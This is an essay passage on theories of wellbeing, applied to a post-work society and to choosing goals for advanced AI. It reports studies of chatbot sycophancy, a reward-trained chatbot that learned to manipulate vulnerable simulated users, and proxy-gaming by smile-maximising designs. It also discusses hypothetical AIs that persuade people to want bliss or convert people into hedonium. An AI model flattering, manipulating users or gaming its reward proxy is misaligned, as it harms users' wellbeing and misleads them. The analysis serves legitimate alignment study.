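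According to Chan and colleagues, who cite the published version of the study, mortality was 79% higher in the year of the closure and still 11% higher twenty years later. The second figure is easy to misread as the death rate in the twentieth year. The working paper gives figures of 84% and 10%, and its long-run figure covers all deaths over the twenty years. The absolute risks were small in the first year, when 0.36% of the men who lost their jobs died, against 0.20% of the comparison group. Over twenty years, the shares were 11.7% and 10.6%.

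Most of the extra deaths in the first year after job loss came from heart and circulatory disease. Deaths from external causes more than doubled, while cancer deaths did not clearly rise. Job loss also led to more suicides and suicide attempts, mainly in the first three years.

Researchers disagree about how long the risk of death stays higher after people lose their jobs. An earlier Swedish study found no extra deaths after the first four years, but a Pennsylvania study found that annual death rates were still 10% to 15% higher after twenty years. In Finland, a VATT study found a higher risk throughout a twenty-year period. For every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, there were 27 additional deaths in five years, including deaths among their partners.

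These deaths are a problem for a hedonist who relies on mood surveys, because the surveys leave out people who have died. A man who dies at 45 loses all the pleasure he would have had afterwards. The hedonist can count that loss as a harm, but she can't infer from survivors' diaries that losing a job is nearly harmless. It may also matter that the Germans who were having good days had all been unemployed for at least a year, whereas the Danish risk was highest in the first year of unemployment.

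A eudaemonist can't easily claim the deaths as support either. A heart attack within months of a factory closing is more likely to reflect shock or fear about money than a lack of opportunities to flourish. The Danish study also included men who soon found another job, so it measures the effect of losing a job rather than the effect of living without one.

### Pay, structure and a little volunteering

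Psychologists have argued about why losing a job causes distress. Marie Jahoda proposed in 1981 that employment has a manifest benefit, pay, and five unintended *latent benefits*: a daily structure, contact with other people, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in a collective purpose. She thought losing these caused most of the distress of unemployment. David Fryer replied in 1986 that the main cause was losing the pay, because people who are short of money can't plan ahead or do much about their situation.

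If Fryer was right, a post-work society could prevent most of the harm by sharing out what the machines produce. On Jahoda's account, Marta could still suffer much as unemployed people do now, even with a generous income.

An Australian study that Chan and colleagues cite compared the two theories and found some support for both. Financial strain was the best predictor of how unemployed people were doing, but status, time structure and collective purpose also mattered, while social contact and regular activity did not. The German diaries also suggest that people do not need jobs for company, since the unemployed spent an hour and 42 minutes a day socialising and the workers 53 minutes. However, the Australian data come from a single point in time, so they cannot rule out that people described their days as shapeless because they were unhappy.

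Some of the latent benefits of work may be fairly easy to replace. Chan and colleagues report that older adults who volunteer tend to have greater life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose and better physical and cognitive health. The benefits appear at one hour a week and grow little beyond two hours. Healthy, outgoing people are more likely to volunteer, so these findings probably overstate the effect of volunteering. Even so, they suggest that Marta wouldn't need another forty-hour week to replace these benefits of her work at the pharmacy.

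Volunteers also benefit more when they feel appreciated. A school in a post-work society might be very glad to have Marta for two hours on a Thursday, but in the post-instrumental condition she would know that it had no practical use for her.

### People who could stop

In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working, which suggests that people want to work even when they don't need the money. Winners who see work as central to their identity, or who have rewarding jobs, are the least likely to stop working.

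But many of the winners couldn't really afford to stop working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which would not support most people for life. In one of the American studies, the average was $7.2 million overall and $5.2 million among those who kept working. If both averages cover the same winners and 85% of them kept working, those who stopped had won about $18 million on average. So winners may be much less willing to work as the prize grows.

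Winners also use the money to work less. Some of the Swedes took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. This is roughly what Keynes hoped for. We can't tell from this whether the winners value the work itself or the company and standing that come with it. If a winner quit, most of her friends would still be busy on weekdays.

Musk said that people would find ways to be happy without work, and pointed to retirees as an example. They are better evidence than lottery winners because they have stopped working, and the evidence mostly supports him. More than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In a study that tracked people through retirement, wellbeing hardly changed for about 70%, dipped and then recovered for about 25%, and improved steadily for about 5%, often after they left jobs they disliked. The study found no group that stayed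 worse off, though its sample included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring.

Retirement looks worse on eudaimonic measures. On average, people's sense of purpose drops slightly when they retire, though those leaving low-paid or physically demanding jobs often report more purpose afterwards, presumably because the job gave them so little. Retirement also seems to cause some decline in memory and other mental abilities. Researchers have tested this by comparing countries with different retirement rules, which makes it less likely that the link exists only because people retire when their minds are slowing down. A hedonist need not mind the decline unless it makes life less pleasant, but a eudaimonist should find it troubling that people lose some of their capacities when they have more time to use them.

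Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced to retire, for example by illness, a layoff or the need to care for a relative. They have worse physical and mental health than people who chose to retire, even after researchers adjust for income and earlier health. The first generation in a post-work society might resemble these retirees. Marta did not choose to leave the pharmacy, and her colleagues with ten years left to work would have had even less say.

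### State jobs and dependent spouses

A government could avoid some of these problems by giving everyone a job. In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Public employees in Arab countries report greater happiness and life satisfaction than private employees. Chan and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence that guaranteed jobs are compatible with high wellbeing. But the public jobs offered better pay, more security and a lighter workload, which could explain the difference. The comparison is also only with other workers, so it can't show whether a job that exists mainly to employ someone is better for her than the same money and free time.

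The arrangement also made citizens dependent on the state. After oil prices fell in 2014, Gulf governments cut subsidies and often responded to public complaints by restricting civic freedoms. People who live on what machines produce could face the same danger if a government or a few companies controlled the machines.

For spouses who live on a partner's income, choice matters and dependence is risky. One study compared mothers by whether they had jobs and whether they wanted them. Those who stayed at home but wanted to work were doing worst, worse even than those who worked for the money and would rather have been at home. When couples divorce after the age of fifty, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, largely because women have more often given up earnings to raise children.

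For a hedonist, dependence is bad only because it may lead to suffering later. Someone who thinks running one's own life is good in itself can object to dependence even if the money from a partner or a machine never stops.

### When nobody is expected to work

Nobody has studied a whole society without work. Today's jobless live among people who have jobs and mostly think that everyone should. In a recent American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The respondents may be right, but the belief can also be partly self-fulfilling, since a person without a job will find it harder to feel dignified among neighbours who think dignity requires one.

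There is some evidence that the norm that people should work does harm. Across 29 studies, unemployment reduced wellbeing more in countries where that norm was stronger. In Britain, unemployment hurt people less if their partner, the other adults in their household or many people of the same sex in their region were also out of work. If that pattern held when everyone was out of work, people might feel little or no shame about not having a job.

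The Danish mortality data complicate this, because Browning and Heinesen found that closures raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. One plausible explanation is that high unemployment makes being jobless less embarrassing but also makes a new job harder to find. That difficulty would no longer matter if everyone had a secure income without a job. The harm from joblessness would be greatest if automation put half the population out of work and the other half still set the social standards.

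The norm might also take a generation or more to fade. Many people regard retirement as something they have earned, and a twenty-year-old who has never worked couldn't see her free time that way. She might not miss a career she had never expected to have, but studies of retirees can't show this, because nearly all retirees had careers.

Stevenson discusses the case of American housewives, who were spared a great deal of necessary labour by washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food. At first they mostly responded by keeping cleaner houses and cooking more elaborate meals, and in 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Many felt that this work had lost its point, which Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963. The comparison with a future without work is imperfect, because law and custom kept these women out of many other roles, and they may have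 suffered more from confinement than from a lack of necessary work. Friedan recommended education, civic life and creative work, all of which Marta's city could offer. She also recommended a paid job for many women, and by the end of the century 60% of American women were in the labour force, up from less than a third.

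## Pleasure as the goal of an advanced AI

The housewives in Friedan's book had to work out for themselves what would improve their lives. In a post-work society, people might hand that task to an advanced AI and tell it to make everyone as happy as possible. That would be the wrong goal if something besides pleasure matters. Even if pleasure is the right goal, the AI's designers could measure it badly, so that the AI produced smiles or good reviews instead of pleasure.

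Stories about machines that drug everyone into bliss tend to mix up two failures, measuring pleasure inaccurately and pursuing the wrong goal, although they need different remedies. A more accurate measure of pleasure would fix the first. But if pleasure is the wrong goal, a more accurate measure would only make the AI better at reaching it.

### From pleasure to hedonium

An AI that measured pleasure perfectly and maximised it might not need people. It might instead make *hedonium*, a word coined by Carl Shulman, who writes about ethics and advanced technology. *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012) describes hedonium as computronium (hardware that computes as efficiently as physics allows) arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. The Sun gives out vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and advanced hardware could run a copy of an animal's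 nervous system with much less energy than the animal's body uses. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and used a sizeable share of its resources for hedonium, the pleasure of all humans and animals would hardly affect the total.

The argument for replacing people goes like this:

1. Only pleasure has positive value, and only pain has negative value.
2. A greater total of pleasure minus pain is always better.
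3. It doesn't matter who or what feels the pleasure.
4. Human beings produce much less pleasure from the same resources than hedonium would.
5. One should bring about the best outcome available.
6. Therefore, one should convert people, and everything they use, into hedonium.

A human body runs on about 100 watts. If hedonium running on a single watt could produce as much pleasure as Marta feels, the energy that keeps her alive would produce a hundred times as much pleasure if it powered hedonium instead, and the premises give no reason to use it on her.

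Hedonium might not contain anyone like Marta. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how an AI with this goal could free up resources to produce more pleasure. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception and language. It might also look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, or let many minds share most of their machinery.

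Hedonism about a person's good does not lead to this conclusion by itself. If Marta has forty pleasant years ahead of her, killing her is terrible for her on the hedonist's view, because she loses all the pleasure in those years. To justify killing her, one must also add up gains and losses across different beings, treat a new being's pleasure as a replacement for hers, and hold that the larger total decides what to do. A hedonist about wellbeing can reject any of these steps, and might think, for instance, that an AI should serve existing people and may never kill one of them to make room for something happier.

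### Where critics leave the argument

Objective-list theorists reject the claim that only pleasure has value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. On an objective-list theory, such a future might lose almost everything worth having. But they point out that if only conscious experience matters, a civilisation of friends, artists and scientists would waste tremendous resources that could have run happiness machines.

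Other critics accept hedonism but deny that a greater total is always better. Pearce gives priority to reducing suffering, so the case for filling an empty galaxy with pleasure is much weaker for him. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold. If the threshold is 50 units and a scrap of hedonium enjoys 1 unit before it shuts down, creating it makes the world worse by 49, and creating a trillion of them would be a catastrophe. The AI could avoid this by joining the scraps into one long-lived mind. It seems to me a problem for the critical-level view that this change could turn a catastrophic outcome into a very good one, though the total view has its own problems, as the example of Haydn and the oyster showed.

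Most parents reject the claim that it doesn't matter who feels the pleasure. A father would refuse to exchange his daughter for a happier child, and he can do so while still thinking that pleasure is important. Someone can also accept all the claims about value and reject the fifth premise if they believe people have a right not to be killed, however good the results.

The premise about efficiency is empirical, and nobody knows whether it is true. A reader of Shulman's essay objected that pleasure may be much harder to produce than pain, since far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to damage, and that designers of artificial minds need not copy this. His default assumption is that pleasure and pain can be produced equally efficiently. If so, hardware could produce "dolorium", the most pain per unit of energy, as efficiently as it could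 produce pleasure.

It is also uncertain whether such stripped-down circuits would feel anything. If the attitudinal theory is right, pleasure requires liking or wanting an experience, so an AI that removed the faculties needed for this could fill a galaxy with machinery and produce no pleasure. A hedonist should therefore be slow to replace people, who do feel pleasure, with hardware that might not. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* similarly argues that even strict classical utilitarians must, for the foreseeable future, aim at gradients of bliss in intelligent minds rather than raw undifferentiated pleasure.

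In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) considers what would follow if every sentient being experienced more suffering than pleasure. A hedonistic utilitarian AI would then aim for a universe with no sentient beings, because a total of zero is better than a negative one. People report more pleasure than suffering, but evolution may have deluded them about how happy they are.

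### One galaxy in a hundred billion

Bostrom considers what would happen if hedonistic utilitarianism were the true morality and a superintelligence acted on it. He is reluctant to let everyone die for the greater good. In a passage Häggström quotes, he proposes a compromise in which the AI would convert almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but set aside a small preserve, "say the Milky Way", where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years.

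Leaving the Milky Way to people would reduce total pleasure very little. Let G be the pleasure that one galaxy of hedonium would produce, and suppose a hundred billion other galaxies are available. Full conversion yields (10¹¹ + 1) × G, and the compromise yields 10¹¹ × G plus whatever pleasure people in the Milky Way feel. The loss is at most one part in a hundred billion, which is like shortening an eighty-year life by about a fortieth of a second.

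Häggström thinks the fraction is irrelevant. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere shouldn't count in favour of the preserve, just as the survival of seven billion other people doesn't excuse a murder. In his illustration, the preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve would be worse than all the other wrongs in human history combined. Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve. He objects only that someone who acts on this preference can't claim to give morality great weight.

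He is right about the arithmetic of a utilitarian who can decide alone, but the fraction matters if she needs other people's agreement. Suppose hedonists have a 50% chance of getting every galaxy if they insist on all of them. If offering the preserve raises their chance of getting the rest by one part in a hundred billion, they should make the offer. It would probably raise their chance by much more, because few people would resist a plan for distant galaxies as fiercely as a plan to dismantle their children. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes a similar trade, in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread joy through distant galaxies.

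There may be fewer galaxies to divide. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by Robin Hanson in which humanity would eventually meet expanding alien civilisations and control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the low end, giving up one galaxy would mean losing one part in 100,000, equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life, which is still a small loss. A bigger worry is that the hedonists might break the bargain once they no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Under their theory, they should then take the last galaxy too, unless breaking their word would lose them more pleasure elsewhere than they would gain.

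In a later paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) points out that people may not get to choose an advanced AI's goal. If moral truths exist, hedonistic utilitarianism is among them, and any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and obey them, then building a superintelligence would doom humanity. He is sceptical that such truths exist. If they don't, or if machines can know them and ignore them, designers have to decide what goal to give an AI and whether pleasure is enough.

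### Pills for scientists

Yudkowsky thinks pleasure alone is not enough. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls telling the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery by simulating it, that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete, and Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would make sure never to take one.

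This is a smaller version of refusing the experience machine, and a hedonist can explain it in the same ways. Yudkowsky also argues that although people usually enjoy what they choose to do, it doesn't follow that they choose it only for the enjoyment. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he may want to finish the essay as well as relieve the pain. To reduce all values to happiness, a hedonist would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that ever counts as a reason.

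His intuition is that full value requires both a real discovery and someone who takes joy in it. He doesn't claim that art or knowledge is valuable when nobody enjoys it, and he would see no value in a screensaver drawing beautiful pictures in a locked room. Crisp's joyless novelist therefore doesn't count against his view, because she lacks the joy it requires.

One reader of the essay replied that the final reason for any action must be happiness, because "happiness" is our word for that final reason. That makes the claim true by definition but useless to an AI designer. A soldier who dies to save his friends would count as pursuing happiness, and the designer would still have to find out what people want. Another reader doubted that the pill could work, because the scientist's mind would search for the accomplishment and find nothing. A better drug might stop the search. Yudkowsky says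 he would refuse a convincing simulated world even if a pill could make him forget it was simulated.

### Losing one value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts, and that losing just one can make the future almost worthless. In his best-known example, an AI with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. An AI that valued the feeling of helping a friend, but not the help itself, would produce only the feeling. Another might keep making real discoveries in a universe where nobody was conscious to enjoy them. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose loss would matter most.

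Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent machine need not develop anything like boredom, even though it learns by trying new things. It would explore only as long as exploring helped it achieve its goals. Someone with a thousand dinners to eat in a strange city, who cared only about the food, might try thirty restaurants and then go to the best one for the other 970 dinners. People want novelty even when they already know the best option, and he sees no reason for a machine to share that taste.

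A hedonist can answer that nothing is wrong with the replayed experience if it is as good the billionth time as the first. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, endorse futures of repeated bliss or of life in experience machines. If small differences in values ruin the future, these people and Yudkowsky would each ruin it by the other's standards. Even hedonists could disagree, some wanting "hedonium-1" and others "hedonium-2" because their ideas of perfect pleasure differ slightly. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of people, given great power, would produce a future much better than a worthless one. If he is right, the claim that small differences in values ruin the future is too strong as a general rule, at least for differences as small as those between people.

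*On the fragility of values* contains a more technical reply, that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust afterwards. Let U(x) be how good a world x really is, and suppose an AI maximises U + W, where W is some irrelevant extra goal that can only range from 0 to 1. If x* is the best world and x′ is the one the AI chooses, then

U(x′) + W(x′) ≥ U(x*) + W(x*), so U(x′) ≥ U(x*) − 1.

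If the best world scores 1,000, the AI's choice scores at least 999, so adding a small mistake to a complete list of values does little harm. Leaving a value off the list can do much more harm, and hedonists make that mistake if Yudkowsky is right.

A value left out of an AI's goal might still survive as a by-product. A reader of the same essay remarked that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody sets out to. An AI that maximised pleasure might likewise produce friendship, because friends enjoy each other's company. This is a good reason for optimism about weak systems, which have to please people more or less as they are, but a poor one for optimism about Bostrom's AI, which removes memory and language because it can make more pleasure without them.

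### Ten units to divide

A small model shows how leaving out one value could be disastrous. Suppose the value of a future is the square root of its pleasure P times its agency A, where agency means people running their own lives, and that both draw on the same ten units of resources:

V = √(P × A), with P + A = 10.

An equal split of the ten units between pleasure (P) and agency (A) gives a total value (V) of √(5 × 5) = 5. Nine units of pleasure and one of agency give √(9 × 1) = 3. An AI that maximises pleasure alone puts all ten units into P, which doubles the pleasure of the equal split but leaves A at zero, so total value is zero.

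In the model, an AI that weighs agency somewhat wrongly does little damage, since splitting the resources 6 to 4 instead of 5 to 5 lowers the value only from 5 to about 4.9. An AI that ignores agency completely does the most damage possible.

However, the model begs the question as an argument against hedonism. By multiplying pleasure by agency, it assumes that pleasure without agency is worth nothing, which a hedonist denies. Under the hedonist's formula, V = P, the equal split scores 5 and the AI's choice scores 10, and agency matters only when it helps to produce pleasure.

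One can also reject hedonism without accepting the square root. If value were the average of pleasure and agency, every split between them would score 5, and ignoring agency would not reduce the total value. The experience machine surveys don't support the idea that pleasure is worthless on its own, since many respondents thought Boris should choose the machine.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of many factors, such as how it treats digital minds and how it divides up space. With ten factors, each at 90% of its ideal level, the product is only about 35%. That falls short of what they call a mostly-great future, one with at least half the value of the best we could feasibly reach. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* contains two objections. First, a product of numbers between zero and one can never be negative, yet a future full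 of suffering could be worse than nothing. Second, with hundreds of factors, the average future might have 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. (A hundred factors at 63% each would produce that figure.) It is hard to believe that a society of happy, free people could have so little value, which is a reason to doubt that value is a product of so many factors.

### Training a machine on smiles

Even if hedonists are right that only pleasure matters, a designer still has to make pleasure the machine's goal, and no one can measure pleasure directly. In "Super-Intelligent Machines" (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that engineers first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the trained recogniser into more powerful machines, using human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment.

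In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard found this absurd. He said that any machine capable of doing that would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that a microscopic picture would not fool it.

They were talking about different parts of the machine, its knowledge and its reward. A superintelligence would certainly know that a molecular picture isn't a happy person. But Hibbard's design rewards it for whatever the recogniser scores highly, and the recogniser learned from photographs and recordings of ordinary people. If a strange pattern scores higher than any human face, the machine gets more reward by making that pattern, even if it knows the designers meant something else. Hibbard later argued, in *Model-based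 Utility Functions* (2012), that an AI should instead build a model of the world from what it observes, and that its goal should refer to the world in that model. This makes it harder for the AI to succeed by feeding its own sensors false data, but somebody still has to specify which features of the model count as happiness.

Testing might not reveal the problem. In an invented example, a weak household robot can cook a good dinner, which produces 5 smiles and 5 units of pleasure, or tell jokes, which produces 8 smiles and 6 units of pleasure. The option with more smiles also gives more pleasure. A more powerful robot can also freeze its owner's face into a permanent grin, which produces 1,000 smiles and −50 units of pleasure. Choosing the option with the most smiles worked in every test, but now it leads to the worst result. Carlsmith describes the general pattern, which AI researchers call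 *extremal Goodhart*, in which two quantities that rise together in familiar cases can diverge when a system searches a much larger set of options for the highest value of one of them.

If an AI tried to maximise pleasure by freezing people's faces into grins, a hedonist would be horrified, because those people would be suffering. She should want the AI to use a better measure of pleasure than smiles. But experiments in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains suggest that how hard people work for a reward is no safer a measure, because they may work for it without enjoying it.

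### Chatbots that learn from approval

Companies already train AI systems on something like Hibbard's principle. In a common method, people compare two answers from a chatbot and pick the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from that model. The score measures immediate approval, which is a proxy for helpfulness and a weaker proxy for happiness.

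Training an AI on human approval rewards flattery, because people like to hear that they are right. Researchers call this flattery *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading AI assistants. They also found that people, and the models trained to predict their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

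OpenAI provided the best-known example on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

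The trial worked as intended but measured the wrong thing. Users liked the model, at least for the length of a conversation, so the episode is a clearer case of a failed proxy than it would have been if nobody had wanted the model.

A company that watches for obvious flattery could still miss more selective manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. This would barely show in an average rating. Because simulated users are easier to read than real ones, the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often.

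### What flattery and heavy use do to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

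The last result matters most for training, because a company that chose chatbots by user ratings would pick the one that made users worse at ending quarrels. But the experiment measured what people intended to do shortly after one conversation. Some may have been right about the quarrel, and others may have apologised later.

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a longer study that is harder to dismiss. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their face-to-face social life and more likely to go back to the chatbot. The study included a group that used no AI, but its main results compare the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, so they are better evidence about flattery than about chatbots in general.

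A hedonist can also object to this, because flattery may reduce the user's total pleasure. Suppose a flattering chatbot adds 3 units of pleasure an hour to a user's daily half hour of conversation with it, but reduces her pleasure by 1 unit an hour during two hours with friends. Each day she gains 1.5 units and loses 2. She might still give the chatbot five stars, because the gain comes while she is using it and the loss comes later. Marta's flattering cello teacher may also have reduced her total pleasure, since she might have enjoyed the next ten years more if she had learned to play.

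Warmth can conflict with accuracy too. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), retrained five models to give warmer answers. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on factual and medical questions, and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. A sad person may feel better for an hour after hearing that her symptoms are nothing to worry about, even if this is false.

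Companies also measure how long users stay. Ruan and colleagues warn that firms have a financial motive to maximise engagement, particularly as they introduce advertising, and that some users become dependent. They cite a newspaper's account of a woman in love with ChatGPT, which lost its memory of her about once a week, when their conversation reached its maximum length. She grieved each time as if after a breakup, though her many messages would count as high engagement.

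The evidence on heavy use is weaker than such stories suggest. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine versions of a four-week trial, which differed in whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and whether the conversations were personal. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. And since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

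Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues reported larger randomised trials, with about 3,500 people, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They varied how strongly a chatbot's replies encouraged a relationship with its user. People found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing, but a month of regular use brought no detectable improvement in their psychological or social health. Companies have since replaced the models in all these studies. Newer models may flatter less, or they may be better at detecting what each user likes to hear, and companies could not tell which had happened from a thumbs-up rating.

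## Preferences, flourishing and choice as goals for AI

Marta, the former hospital pharmacist, and her neighbour Tomas have heard about a treatment that would make them feel wonderful for the rest of their lives and leave them wanting nothing else. Tomas asks an advanced AI for it. He has thought about it for years, he isn't depressed, and he knows it can't be undone. Marta turns it down. An AI that maximised pleasure would treat them both, or turn their atoms into hedonium if that produced more pleasure. A better goal would protect Marta from both outcomes, and would also need to give the AI a good way to respond to Tomas's request.

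### Giving people what they want

The simplest alternative is to satisfy people's preferences, so that Tomas gets his bliss and the AI leaves Marta alone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell developed a careful version in *Human Compatible* (2019). His machine aims only to realise people's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives it reason to ask before doing anything drastic, such as altering Tomas's brain, and to let people switch it off.

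However, a capable system can also change what people want. Suppose Marta's concerts, cello lessons and district meetings take 100 units of resources a year, keeping her in bliss would take 5, and talking her into wanting bliss would take 50 once. An AI designed to satisfy her preferences with as few resources as possible would talk her into it, using 55 units in the first year and 5 each year after that, and she would end up completely satisfied. Unlike Elster's fox, who changed his own mind about the grapes, Marta would have changed hers because the AI persuaded her.

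Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that once AI can shape preferences, what people buy or how long they stay online no longer shows by itself that they are better off. Designers could tell the AI to count only the preferences people had before it influenced them. That would stop it from persuading Marta to want bliss, but if she came to want it after ten years of arguing with Tomas, the AI would ignore her new preference. And in a city where everyone talks to an AI every day, it would be hard to find a preference that no AI had influenced.

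Ruan's own test is whether a commitment is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. Tomas's wish meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the treatment would take away his ability to change his mind.

Another option is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a forerunner of its approach but doesn't assume that people's values would converge on one answer. Yudkowsky's proposal also weakens Marta's protection, because if the AI calculated that a wiser Marta would want bliss, her actual refusal would count for little and she couldn't check the calculation.

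### Flourishing as a target

Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI researchers have concentrated on stopping AI from doing harm, much as psychologists once concentrated on mental illness. They call what is missing *positive alignment*, which means building AI that stays safe while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing in ways that users help to define.

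They would combine hedonism, desire theory, objective-list theory and theories based on human excellence rather than choose between them, arguing that good character helps people achieve worthwhile goals, which in turn satisfies and pleases them. This works for Marta's cello, which all four theories can recommend, but it doesn't help with Tomas's request, because the theories disagree about it.

They would measure success by whether an AI acts as a scaffold or a crutch. An AI that teaches Marta Portuguese succeeds if she can eventually hold a conversation without it. Since studies of long-term growth are slow, they suggest using quick changes in a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others as early signs. But flattery like that of Marta's cello teacher can make someone feel more competent when they haven't improved.

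Ruan and colleagues offer a more explicit measure. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and they would combine people's own reports with other data. For relational wellbeing, for instance, they list loneliness and trust, but also how often people meet and how many of them volunteer. A weighted sum of the six gives total flourishing, F. *Return on flourishing* is the change in F divided by the resources spent:

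RoF = ΔF / C.

Suppose Tomas scores 5 out of 10 on all six dimensions. Permanent bliss raises his emotional score to 10 but cuts his relational and spiritual scores to 1, because he stops seeing anyone or pursuing anything. With equal weights, his average falls to 4.5, so the AI should refuse. If emotional wellbeing counts double, it rises to about 5.3, and the AI should agree. Dividing by cost favours bliss even more, because an electrode is much cheaper than a theatre.

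Ruan and colleagues anticipate this kind of problem and don't let the total decide by itself. They would ordinarily approve an AI project only if it met five conditions:

1. It produces a net gain compared with what would have happened otherwise.
2. No important dimension falls below a level agreed in advance.
3. No group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights and measures.
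5. No feasible alternative does better.

With a minimum of 3 for each dimension, Tomas's bliss fails whatever the weights.

In her later paper Ruan makes these limits central. She defines value as a lasting improvement in what people and communities can do and be, and she wants evaluators to report its dimensions as a profile of separate scores. Evaluators may combine the scores to compare options, but only for a particular decision and only above certain minimums. These minimums cover basic health and security, agency, fair treatment of minorities and the state of the planet. An institution could enforce them with vetoes or very steep penalties. On this account, a gain in entertainment can't make up for the loss of basic health or freedom.

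In one of her examples, two firms use the same AI to halve the human hours needed per unit of output, and both make more profit. One quickly dismisses some of its staff and monitors the rest more closely. The other shortens the working week, shares its profits and lets employees help redesign their jobs. The firms would look about equal financially, but their flourishing profiles would differ on almost every line. The example shows why she evaluates an AI together with the institution that uses it, though she chose the details to make the contrast clear.

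Permanent bliss would also make the questionnaires hard to interpret. A blissful Tomas might answer 10 both when asked how meaningful his life was and when asked how he felt about his friends. Only the records of whether he ever saw his friends would show the change. A eudaemonist would trust the records, while a hedonist would ask why they should outweigh a happy man's sincere report.

It is also unclear how far either framework is meant to guide a machine directly. Ruan and colleagues give an objective for AI, R = αΠ + βF, in which Π is profit or some other conventional target and β, the weight on flourishing, grows as goods become abundant. But they say return on flourishing is not ready to serve as an AI's reward. Ruan goes further in the later paper and argues that nobody should install her theory as a single reward. She would keep people in charge of the weights and make systems easy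 to withdraw. That seems wise, because an AI that maximised a flourishing score could learn to manipulate the indicators, just as another might learn to manufacture smiles.

### What researchers have tested

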